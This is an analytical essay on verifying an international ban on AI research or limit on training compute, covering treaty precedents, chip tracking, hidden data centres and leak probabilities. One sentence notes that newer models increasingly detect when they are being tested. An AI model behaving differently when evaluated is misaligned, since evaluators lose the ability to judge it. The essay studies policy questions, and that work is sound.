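MIRI thinks governments would see it this way if they understood the risk. On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call AI development "a race to suicide". The site's page *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* grants that a state might be reckless enough to race if it expected a 95 percent chance of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares think the real odds are far worse. But they say a ban would still need monitoring and enforcement, by military force if nothing else works, because some leaders may never be convinced.

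Others doubt that fear will be enough. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful" in 2024; he is quoted in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay that rejects the pessimistic reading. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, warned that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", although its argument was about America stopping alone. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at the RAND Corporation, still calls the problem a prisoner's dilemma. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, Root (2026) found that adding existential and systemic risks to his games could create conditions for cooperation. The dispute is largely about what leaders believe,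 which game theory can't settle.

The US and Chinese governments have acknowledged the danger more openly since 2025, when Scher and colleagues found no political will for a halt. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to exchange views on the "risks and benefits" of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American statement mentions "super intelligence", but President Trump prefers that name for AI in general, so it does not show that his government fears superintelligence in MIRI's sense. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to compare methods of testing advanced models and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

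None of this limits research, and both governments still want to win. Trump does not want to share the American lead, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. In the same article, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Roussel and colleagues would expect a state in that position to be harder to persuade than the leader. McGuire thinks talks could still help both governments understand the risks, and the trust argument depends on that change of belief.

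### The objection that only the scrupulous obey

Critics reply that a ban removes careful researchers and leaves the research to everyone else. Scher and colleagues agree that this is true of a partial halt. They estimate that by stopping alone, the United States would gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China without enforcement elsewhere might gain a couple of years.

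The best argument that a ban would work without inspection is that the law can influence companies that ignore moral arguments, because they still have investors and fear prosecution. Some developers also race mainly because they expect others to, and a ban could weaken that expectation. Elon Musk, for example, has indicated that he joined because the race would happen without him. A ban would also deprive violators of help from those who obey it. Reckless developers can now use methods that careful scientists publish and hire people those scientists have trained. Under a ban, they would keep existing knowledge, but far fewer people would add to it.

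This reply is much weaker against a secret state project. A government can promise its scientists immunity, pay them well and tell them that the enemy is doing the same research. Some scrupulous people might then join out of patriotism. A government's decision to start such a project depends more on what it believes about its rival than on the law.

The developers who remain may also take less care. Suppose a ban cuts the chance that anyone builds superintelligence within ten years from 50 to 10 percent. The danger over those ten years still falls unless the remaining developers are more than five times as likely to lose control as developers would be without a ban. MIRI expects almost any developer using present methods to lose control, so it sees little difference between a careful developer and a careless one. Someone who gives a careful company a good chance of success and a secret military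 project almost none has much more reason to worry about who is left.

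## The case for limiting computing power and leaving research free

A third position in the dispute drops the research ban and keeps the limit on compute. Its main principle is that states should promise only what other states can check. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argue that an agreement will probably have little effect on states if nobody can detect violations. They cite cyber weapons, which states can develop and stockpile in secret. On this view, a research ban would add little restraint to a compute limit and might do harm. A government accused of secret research can't prove that it did none, and its accuser often can't support the charge without exposing its spies. If the same treaty contains both promises, a dispute over research could end the compute limit too, even while both sides are complying with it.

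A compute limit also affects only the few companies and governments that can afford thousands of chips, whereas a research ban affects universities, journals and private conversations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only large-scale computing so that verification does not intrude on smaller projects. It warns that careless verification could hinder innovation and concentrate information and power. If scientists publish their methods, regulators can also work out how much compute a dangerous capability now takes, while under a ban the people who know would have reason to keep quiet.

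Evidence also suggests that compute matters most at the frontier. According to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), the compute behind leading models grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period it covers, while methods that all developers shared improved efficiency only 7.5-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an estimate that better software accounts for 46 percent (range 31 to 71 percent) of the growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, and more compute accounts for the rest. A freeze on compute might therefore remove about half of this growth without banning any research.

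### The 1963 test ban

The model for this approach is the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had been negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, and underground tests were a major obstacle. An explosion in the air scatters radioactive debris that other countries can detect with their own instruments. But seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet Union would accept only three inspections a year, the United States wanted seven, and they never agreed on a number. Daley says they also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The final treaty left out underground tests and banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which the countries could monitor without inspectors.

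The three governments then tested underground for decades. The last Soviet test was in 1990 and the last American one in 1992. Countries have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, about three quarters of them underground, and most of the underground tests came after the treaty. France and China did not sign and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. Fallout declined a great deal, but weapon designers could still develop new warheads. Meanwhile, an international group of experts spent two decades working out how to detect underground tests. Their work went into the verification system of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has still not entered into force.

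Supporters of a compute limit can fairly say that the 1963 test ban treaty achieved something because its negotiators left out underground testing, which they could not agree how to inspect. The comparison fails in one important respect, however, because AI research would undo a compute limit. Every better method lets developers achieve more with the compute they are allowed, whereas underground testing put very little fallout into the air and so did not undo the ban.

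### What inspectors could check at a data centre

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors could check a known site. They would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. The operator would log what the chips do, and inspectors would repeat some of the logged work on computers that both sides trust to check whether the log is true. The site would pass if the unexplained chip time is too short for a banned run.

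The difficulty of verifying a limit on computing power depends on how high the limit is. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume in the MIRI draft, 5,000 H100s perform 10^24 operations in about 2.3 days. The operator of a site that size would have to account for more than 99 percent of its chip time over a year to show that it had not broken a limit of 10^24 FLOP. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, a banned run would occupy the whole site for nearly eight months, so a much less precise log would be enough. Baker and colleagues consider only the use of thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months already perform about 10^25 operations, ten times the MIRI ceiling, so their findings apply better to a higher limit than the one MIRI wants.

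They propose six layers of verification, each of which could eventually provide separate evidence of compliance:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, a site's power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The last three need little preparation, but Baker and colleagues are unsure how well they would work. They expect a violator could get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress on them. Their report is a working paper without formal peer review.

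Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. To protect secrets, they propose that the operator's equipment produce a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes the content of a record without revealing it. The operator later gives the full record to a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected. Software there checks that the record matches the string and complies with the rules, and neither side sees the other's data. Devices outside the chips might take only months of focused work to build and install, but new features on the chips would take years. The neutral data centre still has security problems with no publicly known robust solution.

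These conclusions rest on deliberately pessimistic technical assumptions. Harack and colleagues assume that developers can train a model across many small sites with little loss, that methods improve quickly, that armies and spy agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover that work too. Their political assumptions are more optimistic. They write that AI computing will remain largely unverifiable without the will to build the system. Scher and Thiergart likewise assume that the great powers will be about as determined as the United States was after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The three reports are not fully independent, since Scher also contributed to Harack's report, and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, contributed to both Harack's and Baker's.

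To find hidden computing sites, Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of searching for the buildings, because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips. A building with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, as much as some 5,500 American homes, and they think a state could hide it. Twenty such buildings would hold 100,000 chips, and a state could probably afford to link them for a single training run if that added, say, 30 percent to the cost. One possible remedy, which works only for chips that inspectors have already found, is to limit the data flowing in and out of each group of, for example, 128 chips. The chips could still run a model to answer users' questions, but they could not efficiently join a larger training run.

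### How research wears the limit away

Even perfect inspection would not stop better methods from weakening the limit. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes two effects. A dangerous model may come to need less compute than the limit allows, so that a company can train it legally at a monitored site. Later it may need so little that someone can train it on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor.

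The MIRI draft treaty would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. If methods become three times as efficient every year, a legal run three years later will achieve what would have taken 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, or 27 times the cap, when the treaty began. That is more than the compute used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and which outside estimates put at roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP. (OpenAI has not published the figure.) The legal model would probably be better than GPT-4, because OpenAI trained GPT-4 with the methods of 2022 and developers under the cap could also use later ones.

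If research went at a quarter of that pace, taking four years to make one year's progress, the cap would allow the equivalent of only 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP after three years. With sixfold yearly gains, the cap would allow the equivalent of 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP at full pace and 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP at a quarter of it.

A research ban could add to a compute limit the difference between the two paces, a factor of about 12 with threefold gains and about 56 with sixfold gains. A ban therefore makes more difference the faster methods would otherwise improve. In the earlier square-root illustration, a quarter of the pace corresponds to about 6 percent of the former research effort, within Scher's guess of 1 to 10 percent for the whole MIRI agreement. The compute limit itself might cause some of this slowdown.

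### How fast methods improve

Estimates of the rate differ widely. The threefold figure comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a study of 231 models. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months, or yearly gains of 1.8 to 5.3 times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a later analysis of benchmark scores that found a factor of about six. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, gives a best guess of ten, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. The highest estimate, about 60, comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

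One reason for the spread is thin data. Companies often do not disclose how much compute they used, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so a trend line may rest on a handful of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models directly and found yearly reductions in compute of 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10. It calls the method "quite unreliable". Statistical assumptions also affect the estimates. The newsletter essay admits that an earlier paper falsely assumed all companies had equally good methods at any one time, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower than that paper estimated.

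The studies also measure different things. Epoch AI's study covers improvements only in pretraining, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also arrives at about three times a year, but it infers this from the falling price of running finished models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. MIRI's figure is for catching up, meaning the least compute anyone has used to match an existing level of capability. Catching up can take little compute because developers can train a small model on the output of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities and took 3 percent of the compute. Under a cap, developers could still train small models on the output of existing large ones, but nobody could legally train larger ones. Developers might therefore match today's best models quickly and then find it much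 harder to surpass them.

Researchers also disagree about how much algorithmic gains depend on the scale of a training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments that retrained older designs with and without later innovations. In small runs, all the innovations tested cut the compute needed by a combined factor of about 8, whereas an earlier estimate for a decade of progress was 22,000. The paper attributes most of the gap to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, both of which save proportionally more compute in larger runs. By Tadepalli's calculation from related results, the gains that do not depend on scale are only about 9 percent a year. At that rate, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow the equivalent of 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP after three years.

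That would greatly strengthen the case for a compute limit, but it is weak evidence on which to base a treaty. The experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated the results to runs 100,000 times as large. They also left out improvements in training data, which may account for much of the recent progress and could continue under a cap. The newsletter essay points out that AI capabilities recently improved during a year when training compute grew little.

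The rate could also rise if AI systems take over the research. Tadepalli models whether this could produce ever faster progress on a fixed stock of chips. In the model, this requires AI systems to become able to do a growing share of research tasks, and each chip to get more of that work done. Both improve fast enough in 49 percent of the simulations. Tadepalli does not regard this figure as a probability, and the model leaves out the possibility that a shortage of compute for experiments would slow the research. But a treaty that leaves research free would also allow research by AI systems, unless it controls what they do at monitored sites.

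### Lowering the limit on a schedule

Supporters of a compute limit can reply that the treaty should lower the cap as methods improve. If methods became three times as efficient each year, regulators would cut the cap to a third of its level each year. But the right rate is hard to choose. If regulators assume threefold gains and the true gains are sixfold, the largest legal run becomes twice as powerful every year and eight times as powerful after three years. If they assume too fast a rate, they forbid harmless work. Published research would help them choose, but companies keep some of their best methods secret. *Is there "Secret Sauce"* found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. Daley expects governments to argue about when better methods have made an agreed limit obsolete.

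A falling cap also reaches ordinary computing sooner or later. One H100 running for a month performs about 2.6 × 10^21 operations. The time it takes for a cap of 10^24 FLOP to fall that far depends on how fast methods improve:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Research at full pace | Research at a quarter of the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 times | 69 years | 276 years |
| 3 times | 5.4 years | 22 years |
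| 6 times | 3.3 years | 13 years |
| 10 times | 2.6 years | 10 years |
| 60 times | 1.5 years | 5.8 years |

By then, inspectors would have to worry about single chips. Harack and colleagues note that the most powerful consumer graphics processors are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so a treaty might have to cover them too, or require manufacturers to limit the processors' AI capabilities. Supporters of a compute limit wanted to avoid this intrusion into private life.

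Detection would fail earlier than that. After three years of threefold yearly gains, a violator could match the hidden building's 5,000 H100s with about 185, which draw as much power as some 200 homes. The work chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year, according to figures Scher and Thiergart cite, so a violator with the newest chips would need only as much power as about 50 homes. Close tracking of new chips could keep violators from getting them, but it would not find old chips that had disappeared before the treaty.

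Barnett concludes that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. That may be too pessimistic if the cap on computing power is low. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10^26 FLOP to train with today's methods. A fixed cap of 10^24 would prevent anyone from legally training it for about 4.2 years if training became three times more efficient each year, 2.6 years if it became six times more efficient, and 1.1 years if it became sixty times more efficient. A government that wants a few years to prepare might reasonably accept this and leave research unrestricted. The halt of several decades that Scher and colleagues have in mind would need either much slower research or inspectors who can keep track of very small computers.

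## How far a secret project could get before it came to light

Critics of an unverified ban assume that a hidden team could gain a decisive lead. Defenders assume that it would fall behind or get caught, and supporters of a compute limit assume that watching the large sites is enough. Who is right depends on how many chips and people an advance takes, and on how soon somebody would notice the project. Researchers have made some measurements of the chips needed, but the evidence on detection is mostly expert judgment.

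### What it costs to discover a method

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that about half of recent innovations in pretraining needed no more than eight H100 chips. He listed 36 improvements used in two prominent open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or their predecessors. For each one, he used the paper that introduced it to add up the operations behind every model its researchers had trained and to work out the combined speed of their chips. He then counted how many of the 36 would have been possible under various limits. About half would also have been possible under a limit on total operations equal to the training of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or roughly 10^21 FLOP.

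Some of the experiments below used very little compute. The last column shows how long each would take on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft does not require to be declared, at the speed Scher and colleagues assume. Small experiments rarely use chips that efficiently, so the real times would be longer.

| Innovation | What it does | Operations in the original paper | Time on 16 H100s |
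|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into the fragments a model reads | 9 × 10^18 | 10 minutes |
| Transformer | Network design of today's language models | 4 × 10^19 | 42 minutes |
| RMSNorm | Keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range | 1.4 × 10^20 | 2.4 hours |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up a central step of the transformer | 6.2 × 10^20 | 11 hours |
| ZeRO | Spreads the memory load of training over many chips | Negligible | Needs about 50 H100s at once |

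The inventors of the transformer ran their experiments on one machine with eight chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100. ZeRO and eight other innovations took almost no computing operations, because most of them do the same mathematics more efficiently and a few trial steps are enough to show that they work. But those steps may need many chips at once.

Barnett, who works at MIRI, lists several reasons for caution. He counted only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and later work that confirmed a method at larger scale. He also left out the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google, and everything that happens after pretraining. On the other hand, the researchers he studied had plenty of chips and little reason to use them sparingly. A team with few chips would run smaller tests and abandon the hopeless ones sooner. His count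 also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer, so half of the innovations is not the same as half of the progress.

The computation used to develop an innovation is also growing. Among innovations for which it could be measured, it rose about 2.5-fold a year (95 percent interval 1.9 to 3.4), much faster than chip prices fell. If that continues until 2028, the typical innovation will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and a team with 16 chips would spend two years on a single one. But part of the growth probably reflects what laboratories could afford rather than what the research required.

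### Why small experiments can mislead

A small experiment is of limited use if it cannot show which method will work in a large model. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older network design, at several sizes. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a low standard of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolated to the large training runs of 2023, the advantage of even an early transformer grows to about 350 times. Someone who saw only the smallest runs would have recognised that the transformer was better but greatly underestimated by how much.

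Small runs have also led experts to a wrong answer. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues showed that the rule gave too little compute to data. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of Kaplan's models. Kaplan's rule and Hoffmann's perform about equally well in the range Kaplan tested and diverge only in larger runs. A hidden team with a few chips would have had no reason to doubt the old rule. At the scale of 2023 training runs, following it took 3.7 times as much compute as necessary.

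Gundlach's group estimates that the transformer and the corrected rule account for 88 percent of the efficiency gains it could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. The group concludes that a limit on compute would hinder the discovery of new methods as well as their use. It adds that some methods may hurt performance in small models but improve it in large ones, in which case a small team would discard them.

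But the group's own experiments partly answer this. The group trained models of several sizes, compared how fast each design improved, and found the transformer's growing advantage with runs of at most 10^18 FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in about a minute. A secret team could use the same technique to choose candidates, but it would often choose badly because, unlike Gundlach's group, it would not know in advance which design had won. Scher cites the experience of two Google researchers, Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, that many ideas do well in small experiments and then scale poorly. A few people with a few chips can therefore produce promising methods, but they eventually need a large run to find out which ones are good.

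### What a hidden site could train

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could perform 10^22 operations in a week, enough to train a small model. Scher and colleagues say models of that size have so far appeared harmless. In two years, the same chips could perform 10^24 operations, a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

These times assume that the chips run at half their top speed in a fast, low-precision number format, an assumption Scher and colleagues call "realistic but optimistic". DeepSeek's reported figures suggest that training would be slower. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million hours of chip time on H800s, a weaker version of the H100. At that rate, 16 chips would need about 24 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and more than six years to reach 10^24. If DeepSeek understated its chip time, as some people suspect, training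 would take even longer.

The same comparison also suggests that a hidden team could manage with less computing. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.84 million hours on better chips, eleven times as many as DeepSeek's model, and performed about as well or worse. DeepSeek trained its model while American export controls limited its supply of chips, which fits Barnett's suspicion that scarcity pushes researchers towards efficient methods. A secret team could also start from one of the many large models that developers have openly released. The MIRI draft limits further training of such models to 10^23 FLOP, which sixteen H100s would reach in 73 days on the optimistic assumption and in about eight months at DeepSeek's rate.

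A state could hide more than 16 chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined how small a computing site must be to look like other buildings. The main clue is its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents must shed about 10 megawatts of heat, and the equipment for that is conspicuous on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 needs equipment that resembles what hospitals and hotels have on their roofs. The table combines these findings with the speed that Scher and colleagues assume.

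| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Operations in a year | What shows from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 kW | 2 years | 5 × 10^23 | Nothing distinctive |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 4 months | 3 × 10^24 | Nothing distinctive |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | 3 × 10^25 | Ordinary commercial cooling |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 28 hours | 3 × 10^26 | An unusually large cooling plant |

In one test, software that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this single public analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. But a government that set out to hide a data centre could conceal a larger one than these figures imply. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents,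 though those at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

Records of chip sales put a rough upper limit on how large a secret site could be. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving something like a million chips unaccounted for. Most of these probably belong to small firms with nothing to hide, so the number is not evidence that a secret site exists.

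A thousand hidden chips matter much more than sixteen. On the optimistic assumption, they could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in a year, and Barnett estimates that the leading models of 2025 used between 10^25 and 10^26. A state with such a site could come close to those models without inventing anything, and could test new methods at nearly full scale. The hope that violators could invent methods but never test them is therefore reasonable for lone researchers but much weaker for governments.

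### Who could do the work

Scher's estimate of thousands or tens of thousands of important researchers depends on who is counted. The leading AI companies have thousands of technical staff. Adding every software engineer and every employee of a chip company brings the total to tens of millions. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable overall figure, because few people have the skills to advance the most capable systems.

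An intelligence service could keep a list of 20,000 specialists and notice when people on it disappear from view. A project that recruited 200 of them would take one in a hundred. But a ban would put thousands of researchers out of work, so a change of job or a sudden end to publications would be poor evidence that someone had joined a secret project. The list would also miss people who trained after the ban began, and anyone who came from another field with a completely different approach.

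It is unclear how many specialists a secret project needs. Eight people wrote the transformer paper. Training a large model also takes engineers to keep the machines running and people to prepare the data, so a state project with a thousand chips would probably have to share the secret with more people than a small team that only researched methods.

### How outsiders might find out

Scher lists 28 measures that could help governments check compliance with a research ban. Only eight are aimed at secret projects. Most of the others apply to companies that have declared themselves or to chips that inspectors already watch. Five are not verification in the usual sense, such as public warnings by heads of government that nobody may take part in banned research, even under orders.

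Scher puts **whistleblowers** at the top of the measures against secret projects. An employee can tell outsiders what a building is for, which satellite images cannot show. His model is the reward programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The two main difficulties, according to Baker and colleagues, are that a government may block or alter what its employees try to report, and that employees may not know enough to recognise a violation. One of their remedies is for all staff to make visits of equal length to a building that the other side guards, so that nobody can tell who talked. That could work at a known company but not at a secret laboratory, because the other side would not know whom to invite. Testimony can also come very late, as it did from the defectors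 who exposed the Soviet germ-weapons programme.

**Intelligence services** can watch a known suspect much more easily than they can find an unknown project. They can follow the suspect's communications, look for payments for rented chips, notice unusual hiring, and question people close to him. Scher thinks secret AI research is harder to find than the secret weapons programmes of the past, because chips are the only input with a notable physical footprint and research needs few of them. Agencies can also read what scientists publish, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear literature. This would catch people who defy the ban openly, perhaps from conviction, but hardly anyone who tries to keep their work secret.

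**Interviews** rely on the same short list of researchers. Inspectors would ask each one whether they had done banned work since the treaty took effect, and could compare the answers. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors a similar right to question staff at the sites they visit. Scher suggests that the researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent abuse. This would protect honest scientists but make frightened ones less likely to confess to a state project. Lie detectors would add little, because scientists have not established that they are a reliable way to screen people, although the CIA requires them of all its staff.

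Scher and Thiergart judge that whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective, while Baker and colleagues are unsure. No government has tried such a system on AI research.

One way to detect secret research by its results is to **review declared training runs for unknown methods**, as the MIRI draft provides. This works at monitored sites but not at hidden ones, and it misses methods that do not change the trained model, such as better ways of writing its instructions. The review is useful mainly because it forces a violator who wants a large run to hide the site as well, and large sites are the ones that satellites can find.

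The other way to detect secret research is to test models for **unexplained gains in capability**. If a company's compute and methods have not changed, its new model should not be much better than its old one. But testers need access to a model, so they cannot test one that its owner keeps secret. They also have no reliable way to predict how capable a model should be from what went into it, and newer models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. Scher therefore treats a surprising score as a reason to investigate, not as proof. Such a score also appears only after the research has succeeded.

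### How long a secret lasts

Since so much depends on people who talk, it helps to put numbers on them. Suppose every participant has the same small chance *p* of talking in a given year, and nobody's decision affects anyone else's. The chance that at least one of *n* people talks within *t* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nt*)

The table sets *p* at 0.5 percent. That number is invented, and Scher offers no estimate of his own.

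| People who know | Within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5% | 7% | 22% |
| 50 | 22% | 53% | 92% |
| 200 | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

A project of 200 people would more likely than not leak within about eight months, while a team of five would more likely than not keep its secret for 27 years. In the cheating game, a penalty of 5 deterred cheating for a gain of 1 if the chance of exposure was above 20 percent. The chance of exposure would reach that level in the first year for a project of 50 people and in about nine years for a team of five.

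Real secrets often last much longer than the formula predicts. Thousands of people worked on code-breaking at Bletchley Park in wartime Britain, and the public heard very little about it until the 1970s. At half a percent a year, one of them should have talked within a month. (The Soviet Union did learn about the work from a spy on the staff, so a rival may know what the newspapers do not.)

The main fault in the formula is the assumption that people decide independently. Members of one project are selected in the same way, fear the same punishment and often share the same loyalty, so they tend to be all discreet or all careless. Suppose half of all projects are tight, with each member having a 0.05 percent chance of leaking per year, and half are loose, with a 0.95 percent chance. The average is still 0.5 percent, but for a project of 200 people the chance of a leak falls from 63 to 47 percent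 in the first year and from nearly 100 to 82 percent within ten years. A project that gets through its first year without a leak is probably a tight one, and its chance of leaking in the second year is only about 20 percent.

This also changes how much a government can infer from seeing no sign of a secret project. A government might start out thinking it equally likely that its rival has a secret project of 200 people or none at all. After three years with no sign of one, the simple formula would put the chance that it exists at 5 percent. If some projects keep secrets better than others, the chance would still be 27 percent.

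Secrets last for two other reasons. In a large project, many of the staff may not know its purpose. If only 20 of the 200 understand it, the yearly chance of a leak is under 10 percent, even on the simple formula. Leaks also do not always reach the rival government and convince it. If only one report in four does both, the yearly chance of exposure for 200 people drops from 63 to 22 percent.

Governments can make leaks more likely by encouraging informants, which raises *p*, but this works much better against large projects than small ones. If rewards and offers of asylum raised *p* from 0.5 to 2 percent, the yearly chance of a leak would rise from 22 to 64 percent for a team of 50, but only from 2.5 to about 10 percent for a team of five.

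### When AI systems do the research

Scher expects that by the time a treaty takes effect, AI systems will do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, though people still played an important part when he wrote in June 2026. If a project that once needed 200 experts could manage with five people who know its purpose, the yearly chance of a leak under the simple formula would fall from 63 to 2.5 percent. Interviews and lists of researchers would also lose most of their value because so few people would be involved.

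The demand for chips would rise at the same time, because the automated researchers run on them too. A hidden site would have to divide its chips between the AI systems that think of experiments and the experiments themselves. How much this would slow the work depends on how well abundant research labour can make up for scarce compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At zero, more of one input is useless without more of the other. Higher values mean that one can more easily replace the other. The table shows what happens in a standard model if a project gets ten times as much research labour but no more chips, assuming labour and compute are equally important at the start.

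| σ | Research output after a tenfold increase in labour |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | No increase |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times |

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ for leading AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), and got opposite answers from two models. In their baseline model, labour replaces compute easily. In the alternative, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, σ is close to zero. They had limited data, particularly on wages and research compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls their findings inconclusive and suggests that companies could settle the matter by giving their teams random amounts of labour and compute and comparing the results. It would be cheaper to run the same experiment with AI labour instead of human labour, and cheaper still to ask managers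 how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

How far a secret project could get before it came to light may depend on its goal. A team looking for more efficient ways to train small models can learn a lot from small experiments, and thousands of automated researchers might help it greatly. Going beyond the best existing models requires large experiments, so a shortage of chips would hold a team back however many researchers it had.

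A secret project may also still involve people who could reveal it. Tadepalli assumes that the share of research tasks only people can do shrinks as AI improves but never disappears. This is an assumption of the model, not a finding, and even if it is right, a handful of people might be enough to do those tasks.

Three of Scher's 28 measures are meant to prevent this situation, either by stopping developers from building AI systems that can do research or by stopping such systems and the best methods from spreading. A treaty could, for example, limit computer code to 5 percent of a new model's training data and require the model to score badly on tests of research skill. But nobody can yet show that a model lacks an ability, only that a particular test did not bring it out. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems to refuse work that violates an international agreement. They think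 this is probably feasible for 2024 systems after a few years of effort, but perhaps extremely difficult for much more capable ones. A government that trained its own system for a secret project would have no reason to make it refuse such work.

Looking for secret projects would then mostly mean looking for hidden chips. If governments tracked every new chip from the factory, they would only have to find those already missing when the treaty began, but more chips are likely to go missing with each year the treaty is delayed.

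## The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the closest precedent for an unverified ban on AI research. It outlaws a class of weapons, people can do the forbidden work in ordinary laboratories, and no inspectors check whether the parties comply. The Soviet Union broke it for at least seventeen years with a programme that employed tens of thousands of people, so the case also gives some evidence of how long a secret project can stay hidden.

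### Why the United States stopped first

The United States started its biological weapons programme in 1943. In November 1969 President Nixon ended all offensive work, before there was a treaty and without any Soviet promise in return. Biological weapons act slowly and the weather determines where they spread, so commanders had little use for them. If an enemy used them, the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons. They were also cheap enough for poor states to build, so a nuclear power was better off if nobody had them. In his statement Nixon said that mankind already held "too many of the seeds of its own destruction", and he hoped that the American example would encourage others.

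Biological weapons were worth so little to the United States that it was better off forgoing them whatever the Soviet Union did, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma.

Britain proposed in 1968 that negotiators deal with biological weapons first and leave chemical weapons, which armies still wanted, for later. The Soviet Union opposed this until March 1971, and that August it and the United States submitted identical drafts. The convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force on 26 March 1975. By May 2025 it had 189 parties.

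Inspection was unattainable during the Cold War because the Soviet Union would not admit foreign inspectors. Western governments also thought that such a treaty would be hard to verify, and that verification was unnecessary because the weapons seemed so useless. Earlier drafts included limited arrangements for investigating complaints, but the negotiators removed them. Some countries tried to restore them at the United Nations in 1971, and Sweden led another attempt in 1980, but both attempts failed. The case for doing without inspectors relied on the mistaken assumption that the Soviet Union saw as little value in biological weapons as the United States did.

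### What the treaty forbids

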